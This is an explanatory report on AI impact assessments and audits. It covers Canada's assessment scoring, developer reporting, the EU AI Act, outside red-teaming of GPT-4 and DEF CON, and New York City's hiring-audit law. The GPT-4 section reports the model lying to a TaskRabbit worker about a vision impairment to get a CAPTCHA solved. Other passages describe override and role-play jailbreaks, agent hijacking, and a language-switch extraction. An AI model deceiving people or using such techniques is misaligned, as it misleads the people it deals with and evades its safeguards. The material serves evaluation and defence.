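The department also has 60 of the 77 mitigation points, or 78%. This is just short of the threshold, so it gets no deduction. Its score is 90 ÷ 169, or 53%, which puts the chatbot in Level III.

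The department then improves its record-keeping and its appeals process and gains two mitigation points, bringing it to 62 of 77, or 80.5%. The deduction lowers the risk score from 90 to 76.5, which is 45% of the maximum, and the chatbot drops to Level II. One extra point would not have earned the deduction, since 61 of 77 is only 79%. The threshold gives departments a reason to add safeguards, but it also tempts those a point or two short to rate their safeguards too generously.

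A department can also reach a lower level by knowing less, which is odd for a risk assessment. Under the instructions, officials who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. Suppose the company that supplies the language model will not explain parts of how the model works, so the department cannot answer risk questions on which the chatbot would have scored eight points. The total falls from 90 to 82, which is 49% of the maximum, and the chatbot is in Level II without any new safeguards. The same instruction works against the department on the mitigation questions, where an unknown answer earns no credit.

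The department can lower the level only by completing a new assessment with updated information, not by carrying out the safeguards required at that level.

### Coverage, quality and timing

Departments were slow to comply at first. An early article in the trade publication Research Money, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, repeated a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Departments have since published more on the Open Government Portal, including assessments of a mental-health benefit for veterans and of the proof-of-vaccination check in ArriveCAN.

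No official total seems to exist. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted for its third review of the rules asked for a public register of automated systems, stronger oversight, and better assessments that were easier to find. Without a register, outsiders could not tell whether a department with no published assessment had no automated systems or had ignored the rule.

The timing of publication has also been a concern. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release the final results before a system goes into production. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed the timing of release among the challenges and risks, along with peer review and periodic review. For the fourth review, which began consulting in autumn 2024, the Secretariat's *Text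 changes to the Directive* proposed naming the Open Government Portal as the place to publish before production. It also proposed that departments approve each periodic update as well as write it. These documents present late publication as a problem but give no rate, so it is hard to say how common it is.

Fenwick McKelvey, a critic of the design quoted by Research Money, said that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

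Changes to the tool make published scores harder to compare. An earlier version had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. A risk score of 30 is 24% of that total, close to the upper limit of Level I, but only 18% of the current total. Readers therefore need to know which version a department used before concluding that one system is riskier than another. The revisions may well be improvements, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress.

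### When the department did not build the model

The Canadian assessment works best when officials can describe one decision and the system that helps make it. This is harder with a generative model. Applicants may ask a benefits chatbot about debt, immigration or an abusive partner, and its answers could affect them even if an officer decides their benefit claim correctly.

The questionnaire's categories can also obscure the difference between generative models and older software. Officials completing the employment-insurance assessment ticked a box for "content generation", which the form defined as analysing large data sets to sort, triage, personalise and serve content. That definition could describe a program that puts claims in order, and it gives readers little indication of whether a model will invent benefits.

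A department that buys a model may be unable to inspect or test it freely, and the official instructions advise departments to discuss trade secrets and licensing limits with their lawyers. The supplier might also update the model after the department has finished its assessment. A change in functionality should lead to a review, but officials can only start one if they know about the change.

Private companies have similar difficulties. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a study for the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, drew on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies. Many struggled to get the information they needed for impact assessments from the developers of the models they used, typically details of a model's training, capabilities and intended uses. They also found it hard to anticipate the risks of general-purpose models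 and to decide when they had reduced a risk enough.

Berrick suggests that companies ask developers fewer questions, find someone at the developer who can answer them, and consider another model if that fails. This is sensible advice for a large customer, but a small one may have little bargaining power and few alternatives. The advice also does not help if the developer never studied the subject. The companies took part anonymously, and Berrick does not claim that they represent the whole industry. The finding shows that the problem is common among companies interested in AI governance, which are probably better prepared than most.

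### What developers report about social effects

A deployer that cannot get answers directly can turn to the documents that a developer publishes with its model. In 2023 Irene Solaiman and co-authors set out what such documents might cover. Their framework has seven subjects that developers can evaluate before anyone builds a product on a model:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
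- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A second part of the framework deals with wider effects, such as inequality and loss of trust, which depend on how people use the model.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used the seven subjects to examine 186 reports that developers published with their models. They compared these with 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each report on each subject, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. The criteria differed somewhat for environmental and financial costs, where a developer might report its hardware or energy use instead of a test result.

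The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. The method probably accounts for part of this gap. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers on each subject and kept only those that had passed peer review, so these papers were likely to cover the subject in some depth. A developer's release report has to cover many other things. Even so, the developers' scores were low and varied a good deal between companies.

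| Developer | Bias | Environment | Labour | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| Cohere | 1.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Labour was the most neglected subject. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned it, and outsiders rarely covered it either. Sensitive content received the most attention. One interviewee said that companies worry about toxic output because it can damage their reputation, while bias and unequal performance seem less likely to do so.

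The average score for reporting on the environment fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report energy use but largely stopped doing so. The score for reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily, falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovering to 1.09 in the third. Meta had described its bias tests in detail for earlier models, including Llama 2, but made only vague mentions for its most recent release in the sample.

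Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, and some were frank about the reasons. One called the environment a touchy subject and said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Others mentioned practical obstacles, including a shortage of staff and good tests. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, but the decline in environmental reporting is hard to explain by a lack of methods alone.

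Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. They can test a public model for bias without the developer's help, but they cannot count the workers who labelled its training data or measure the electricity it took to train. Some computing providers will not give the postcode of a data centre, which researchers need to estimate its emissions. Outside researchers also concentrate on well-known American and Chinese models, so a department that chooses a less popular one may find very little research on it.

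These scores measure what developers published. A company may have run tests that it never reported, and a detailed report may describe a poor test. But an unpublished test is of little use to a deployer completing an impact assessment unless the developer shares it.

### An international standard and a postponed European duty

In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for AI impact assessments (ISO, 2025). It gives guidance on how to assess the effects of an AI system and its foreseeable uses on individuals, groups and society. It also covers when to carry out an assessment, how to document it, and how to make it part of an organisation's other risk management. ISO recommends repeating the assessment as needed, from design through to monitoring after release. The standard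 is for both developers and deployers, so it could give buyers and sellers a shared idea of what an assessment should contain. But it is only guidance, and developers do not have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, though this requirement does not yet apply. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of a few other systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness. Deployers must send the results to the national authority that supervises the market, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act.

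This was supposed to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. When the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise these systems.

High-risk systems already on the market by that date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, argues that the exemption encourages companies to bring systems to market before the deadline.

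The regulation also changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for some uses of personal data. The original provision, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, said the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. Deployers may now refer to or copy sections of the data protection assessment that already meet one of the obligations.

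EDRi welcomed the decision to keep the rights assessment, which industry had wanted to remove or replace, and accepts that cross-references can avoid duplication. But it worries that deployers will declare the privacy assessment sufficient and do little else. It says most organisations concentrate on data security in privacy assessments, while an automated system can harm people's rights without processing any personal data. The wording of the law gives some protection against this, because deployers can reuse only material that meets an obligation in Article 27. Whether this works will depend on how closely the authorities read what deployers send them.

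The same regulation partly addresses the shortage of information from developers. A company that sells a high-risk system built on another company's model must agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 changes allow authorities to impose fines for breaches of this duty. But the agreement is only between the two companies, so a public office that buys the finished product and has to write the rights assessment still depends on what the seller passes on.

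## Outside red-teaming of GPT-4 and the DEF CON public exercise

Besides writing about GPT-4's possible effects, OpenAI invited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in the model before its release in March 2023. That August, more than 2,200 people at DEF CON, an annual hackers' convention in Las Vegas, tried to make models from eight developers misbehave. Both exercises involved far more outsiders than OpenAI's work with four research partners on GPT-2. After both, it remained unclear what the developers did with much of what the testers found.

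### Who tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting experts the same month. The fullest account of their work is OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which the developer publishes with the model.

The experts came mainly from 13 fields. Some, such as chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, concern deliberate attacks. Others, such as fairness, law, education and healthcare, have more to do with ordinary use. OpenAI picked fields where earlier models had caused concern or where it saw growing interest in using language models, then looked for people with research or industry experience in them.

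OpenAI admitted that the way it recruited outside testers for GPT-4 skewed the group. Most testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or had worked in industry. The company thought its recruitment probably favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. It thanked 41 testers by name and added that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans for the model.

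The testers used an early version of GPT-4 that could follow instructions but had few safeguards, and later versions with safeguards still under development. They did not focus on the base model, which had only learned to predict text, because experts found it hard to draw out the behaviour they were looking for. OpenAI worked in rounds, starting with a guess about which areas were riskiest, having people test them, adding safeguards and testing again. It did not say how many hours each expert spent.

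### What they found and what OpenAI changed

For the work on weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find and explain public information that is hard to locate. But GPT-4's longer answers were often vague or wrong, and testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances, both of which would hinder an attacker. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for weapons work.

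The cybersecurity experts also found mixed results. GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at turning those flaws into working attacks. It wrote convincing deceptive emails when given background on the target.

One tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature and suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternative compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one and had to give a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not say whether the supplier had recognised a university researcher or made a mistake. A team filling in a questionnaire probably would not have discovered this.

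The expert red-teamers influenced the finished model most clearly through its training data, because OpenAI used prompts they had written, along with many others, to train GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. Their work also helped OpenAI decide which automatic tests to build and which safeguards worked best. The system card contains pairs of answers in which the early version complies with a request and the launch version refuses. These pairs show that the behaviour changed in those cases, but OpenAI chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often the fix holds.

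OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than the older GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. On a standard set of prompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Nobody can tell from these figures how much the outside experts contributed, because they compare two different models and OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 on users' prompts and the judgements of paid workers.

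There is less sign that outsiders affected the most consequential decision, the launch itself. OpenAI had spent six months on safety work, partly because it worried that releasing GPT-4 would push rivals into a race. It asked a separate group of expert forecasters what might reduce that pressure. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would both help. OpenAI released the model about seven months after training ended, so it evidently did not wait the extra six months. The forecasters had not recommended a date, though, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for not waiting.

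### Could GPT-4 copy itself?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined the more speculative risk that a model might copy itself to new computers and gather money and other resources without human help. Its evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became a separate organisation called METR.

ARC placed GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers asked whether such a program, running on a rented computer with a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. They tested it on tasks this would involve, such as installing another language model on a new server and getting people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for casual work.

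One of these tasks produced the best-known episode of the review. The model messaged a TaskRabbit worker to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie during a task, which falls short of being able to survive on its own.

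ARC found the model ineffective at the full task, but it had tested only early versions and could not fine-tune them. The released version could handle more text at once and was in some cases better at solving problems. Weakness in both areas had limited the earlier versions. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it wrote that ARC would still need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge one of the model's most serious possible risks.

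ARC's team later published results on versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in *ARC Evals new report*. The team judged that casual users without access to fine-tuning were highly unlikely to come close to the threshold for autonomous copying. It also found that the software around a model made a large difference, and that a developer's ordinary training could unintentionally raise the relevant abilities. Because training can have this effect, a test of an early version is considerably less reassuring.

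METR firmly says that none of this was an audit. The statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had signed non-disclosure agreements and was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to inform a decision about release, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Readers who saw ARC's name in the system card could easily have assumed that the work was an audit.

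### How the DEF CON exercise came about

The public exercise grew out of a stall at DEF CON in 2022, where AI Village, a group that runs events on AI and security at the conference, let visitors try to break image generators. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the organisers wanted to do the same on a larger scale with companies' help. Then ChatGPT came out in November, and social media filled with examples of its failures. Lawyers and communications staff at the AI companies suspected that the hackers only wanted to produce more of them. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had cancelled the planned event.

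Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, a group that promotes wider access to AI, revived the plan for the DEF CON exercise. A trial with community-college students at the South by Southwest festival in March went well enough to interest the companies again. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then backed the event, and the organisers announced it on 4 May.

During the negotiations, the organisers agreed to make the models anonymous and to wait six months before disclosing what participants found. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI, a data company, supplied the testing platform.

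Each participant would get 50 minutes at a laptop, according to CyberScoop's *Hacker vs. machine at DEF CON*. Participants chose from 21 challenges worth different numbers of points, talked to a model, and submitted the conversation if they thought they had succeeded. Graders then accepted or rejected it. The top three players each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, match each challenge to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, such as privacy or protection from discrimination, and give the number of conversations for each challenge. Here are seven of the 21 challenges.

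| What the participant tried to make the model do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 |
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 |
| Explain how to watch someone without their knowledge | 1,114 |
| Assert that some groups of people are less valuable | 773 |
| Do something harmful in another language that it won't do in English | 414 |
| Give false information about US citizens' rights | 275 |
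| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently by overcorrecting | 191 |

The first two challenges account for 23% of all conversations. Participants chose quick or entertaining problems, so the exercise produced much more evidence about arithmetic than about civil rights.

### What a 15.5% success rate means

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported the result as a success rate of 15.5%, which is the share of all conversations. As a share of submissions it is 42%. (The organisers' slides give 45.39%, which does not fit their own counts.)

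Neither figure measures how often a model goes wrong in normal use, because the participants were trying to cause failures and could keep trying within one conversation. Conversations averaged nine messages. The accepted failures also varied widely in seriousness. In one example from the organisers' report, a participant asked for Florida's economic output in the year 2500 and the model gave a number.

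The results cannot be used to rank the companies either. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the report in which the organisers explain that the transcripts did not identify the developer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a complete service with extra filters, so an average across the systems does not describe any of them very well.

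Grading also involved judgement. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, one organiser could not grade several submissions because they lacked the right cultural background. AI Village concluded that one person could sort the submissions, but that several people were needed to decide the final grades.

Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a widely known trick, failed all 580 times that participants tried it, Axios reported. Asking for a story or getting the model to play a role worked better. People often make such requests for innocent reasons, so blocking them all would make a model much less useful. The organisers also warned that ordinary users might accidentally cause the same failures as the hackers. For example, a model may agree with a user who mentions a few opinions and sounds sure of the facts, instead of answering correctly.

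### What happened to the results

About two weeks after the event, the White House described it as a success. Alan Mislove, an official in the White House science office, wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the event had "helped to create norms for continuous, external red-teaming". He said the organisers would give the data to the companies so they could improve their models. He also linked the event to the voluntary commitments on outside testing that AI companies had recently made at the White House.

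That reading was generous, because eight competitors had taken part only once, on condition that nobody could tell their models apart. None of them had been interested in January, so their agreement to appear at a hackers' convention was a real change, but it created no expectation about what any of them should do before the next release.

The organisers published their report on 3 April 2024, almost eight months after the event. Its authors included staff from Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models the hackers had tested, and the organisers sent it to all their partners for review before publication. They said they had carried out the analysis independently. They also made the conversations available to researchers, whereas OpenAI did not do so for its testing of GPT-4. However, the transcripts omit company names, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether a particular developer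 fixed a given fault.

For the 2024 convention, AI Village changed the format. Participants had to use a representative set of examples to show that a model failed often enough to matter, and then submit a report. The developer could accept or reject the report, testers could contest that decision, and independent experts would help settle disputes. This was closer to how software companies handle reports of security flaws. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* explains that single examples can show people where to look but are not a proper evaluation, because a company can dismiss each one as a fluke. AI Village also promised to publish all the data shortly after the convention.

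Researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) left the 2023 DEF CON convention asking what AI red-teaming meant, and they returned in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the new event as less flashy and more procedural. The researchers said they had gained some clarity, but they still had questions about how to do red-teaming and what it can achieve.

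### Does prompting a model count as red-teaming?

The term "red-teaming" comes from military planning and computer security, where a red team examines a whole organisation and might look for a guard who never checks badges as well as a flaw in the software. With generative models, it usually means typing prompts and looking for bad answers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. People with experience of the older practice told the researchers that calling this red-teaming overlooks much of what other fields have learned. Some people used "attack" to mean a malicious act, while others used it for any difficult test.

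This matters because a company can truthfully say it red-teamed a model and still leave readers imagining more thorough testing than took place. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the 2023 GPT-4 system card, where it wrote that much of the work was better described as stress testing and that it was moving towards clearer terms, partly to avoid false assurance. It kept "red team" for the time being because its collaborators were used to the term.

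Singh and colleagues also objected that the public is involved too late. At events like DEF CON, people can criticise a system only after a company has built it, and they have no say in what it builds or where others will use it. A finding about the model may also miss the cause of a harm. In the benefits office imagined earlier, prompting would reveal that the chatbot invents rules, but not that officers have stopped checking its drafts. Singh and colleagues want red-teamers to examine the organisation that makes a model and the setting in which people use it.

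OpenAI chose the testers, decided what they could use and selected which of their findings to publish. It deserves credit for admitting that the group was skewed, but that admission doesn't make the review independent.

Defenders of red-teaming have claimed less for it than the publicity suggests. OpenAI described expert red-teaming as one of several methods, useful for learning about a complicated new model but not a comprehensive assessment. A specialist can tell whether an answer on chemistry is dangerous or just dangerous-sounding nonsense, which an ordinary tester could not. The DEF CON organisers accepted that some testing has to happen in private for security and intellectual property reasons, and presented public events as an addition to it. Singh and colleagues themselves thought such events taught people a good deal about how models fail.

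These replies support red-teaming as a way to find problems, but not as a way to certify a model, because a reader would first need to know who tested it, for how long and which version they tested. The GPT-4 system card gives only some of this information, and no common reporting format required OpenAI to give more.

### Protecting testers whom nobody invited

The DEF CON participants had permission to test the models, but someone who tries the same things on their own may be breaking the developer's terms of service, and the developer can close their account or sue. In March 2024, 23 researchers proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), which reported that companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

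They drew on informal discussions with colleagues to describe how fear of this affects research. Some people delay a study or choose a safer subject. Others share their findings only with close contacts, so neither the public nor other researchers hear about them. Informal discussions cannot show how common this is, and there is no record of studies that were never started. But researchers have a clear incentive to be cautious, particularly if they need the same account for other work.

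One of the proposal's two parts is a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The policy sets out what they may test and how they should report flaws. The idea is familiar from computer security, where the US Department of Justice has said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith research. Longpre and colleagues wanted to extend this protection from security flaws to any model behaviour that a developer's rules forbid, including bias and harmful advice.

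The second part, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts, but it is harder to arrange. Suppose a doctoral student wants to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice to people in distress. The student has to send hundreds of messages that the company's automatic filters are designed to catch, and the filters cannot distinguish a conscientious researcher from an abuser. Longpre and colleagues suggested that the company could either let trusted universities or non-profits approve accounts in advance or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

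Approval in advance would keep the study running but might favour people at well-known institutions. Anyone could appeal, but the student would lose access in the meantime. Either option is probably better than the programmes through which companies gave selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances, and some applicants never heard back.

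Abusers could pose as researchers, but the design limits this risk because the protection depends on following agreed rules, and companies could still enforce their policies against everyone else. A larger limitation is that the safe harbour covers only models already on sale. It would not let anyone inspect a model's inner workings or delay its release. Longpre and colleagues asked for voluntary commitments, so researchers would be protected only at companies that made them.

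Developers benefit from people they never recruited. More than 50 experts tested GPT-4 before its release, but OpenAI learned from someone outside that group, the software engineer Shane Jones, that the model sometimes allowed a request in code that it refused in plain English. Jones had pointed this out publicly, and OpenAI added a note to the GPT-4 card thanking him.

### From an experiment to a standard section

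OpenAI continued outside red-teaming after GPT-4 and improved one weak part of it, testers' access to near-final models. ARC had never seen the final GPT-4, but in the fourth phase of outside testing for GPT-4o, a later model that can hold spoken conversations, 65 red-teamers tested candidates for the final model through the phone app, as customers would use it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes their task as exploring what the model could do, looking for new risks and testing the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* presents the company's own tests for harmful content, false statements and bias, followed by the results of an outside red-teaming campaign.

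At OpenAI, outside red-teaming went from something the company had to explain at length to an expected part of a release. But OpenAI still ran the process and published the account of it, and a routine section in a system card may not be very informative.

Public competitions have become larger and more specialised, and governments have taken part. NIST, the US standards agency, has described one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. An agent is a model that can act, for example by running code or operating a computer, and an attacker hijacks it by getting it to follow the wrong person's instructions. Participants succeeded at least once against each of the 13 frontier models tested. NIST's AI centre, its British counterpart and several developers worked together on the data. There were about 14 times as many attempts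 as there were conversations at DEF CON in 2023, and they concentrated on one kind of failure, which makes the results easier to interpret.

In 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, held a challenge that addressed a gap in both 2023 exercises, testing in languages other than English. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) compares attempts to extract protected information from a model in two languages. Participants used 58 techniques and took more than an hour to succeed in English, while a simple question worked immediately in Khmer. This is one comparison, and IMDA planned to publish a full analysis later that year, but it fits OpenAI's warning in the GPT-4 card that it had designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English.

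## New York City's law on yearly bias audits

No law required the outside red-teaming described so far. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring software for bias every year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

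The city council passed the law in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, to regulate software that scores or sorts job applicants. It matters for generative models because it is an early test of whether a government can make AI audits compulsory and get companies to repeat them. The employer has to arrange the audit, but usually rents the software from a vendor that holds most of the information. Companies building on generative models face the same problem.

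### What employers have to do

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, narrowed this phrase in its rules. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law covers a tool only if the employer does one of three things:

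- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement

Suppose two banks rent the same program, which gives every CV a score out of 100. One bank interviews whoever scores highest, so it needs an audit. The other weighs the score equally with three other factors, so it doesn't need one.

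An employer must have a covered tool audited, no more than a year before using it, by someone with no financial stake in the result. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that a tool will assess them, what the tool looks for, and how to request another process. The employer doesn't have to grant that request unless another law requires it, such as to accommodate a disability.

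Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But an employer can publish very poor audit results and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The council was relying on publicity to steer applicants away from unfair employers and lead employers to look for fairer software.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

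Say 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 120 of the men (30%) and 78 of the women (26%).

Impact ratio for women = 26% ÷ 30% = 0.87

The men's ratio is 1, because they were selected at the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a discriminatory effect. This tool passes, but it would have failed if it had advanced only 70 women, because their ratio would have been 0.78. Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio.

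The result depends heavily on whom the auditor counts. Suppose another 100 applicants didn't give their sex. The auditor reports how many there were but leaves them out of the ratio. If all of them were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's true selection rate would be 78 out of 400, or 19.5%, and their ratio would be 0.65.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this worst-case calculation for the audits they could find, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audits gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below the pass mark of 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty.

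Audits can also miss disparities in tools that give scores, because the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, while employers choose their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

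An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can post an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data. Pooling data from different jobs can hide bias against women in one job when there is bias against men in another. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

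Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Indigenous applicants. The law doesn't require them to check for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. It also doesn't require a comparison with human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 can't tell whether asking for a human would help.

### How many employers published an audit

Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits in October and November 2023. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as an applicant might. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample is skewed towards professional jobs.

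| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **All** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' reading of the law. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

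The study can count the employers that show they have complied, but it can't show how many of the other 95% or so broke the law. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be hiding it, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. In every case, outsiders see a website without an audit, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

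The main reason is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to emails sent on the researchers' behalf, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not really covered. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though this doesn't show whether its hiring became fairer.

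Employers also appear to hold back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in interviews that many of the available tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit could be rational, because the maximum fine for one violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help federal regulators or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive case. Wright and colleagues say their data fit this explanation but do not prove it.

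A larger collection of audits was somewhat less favorable to the tools. Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits by November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier count, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. The researchers also did a first check of whether employers repeated their audits. For 25 audit reports from 2023, they found only 13 successors from 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools or published later, but this is weak evidence that employers audit every year.

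### What auditors said about the work

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the aim but thought the law worked poorly. One compared it to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made.

Getting data was often the hardest part. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor that built the tool often has the data and has no legal duty to cooperate. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". Others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendors and clients. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and wrongly believed that this made bias impossible. The rules forbid auditors to guess these characteristics, but interviewees said this still happened, often based on people's names. One client assumed that half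 its applicants were women because about half the population is.

The rules gave auditors a formula but little guidance on which data to use in it. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". The rules allow test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Those audits cannot show how the tool treats real people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes the more general point that the rules let auditors decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

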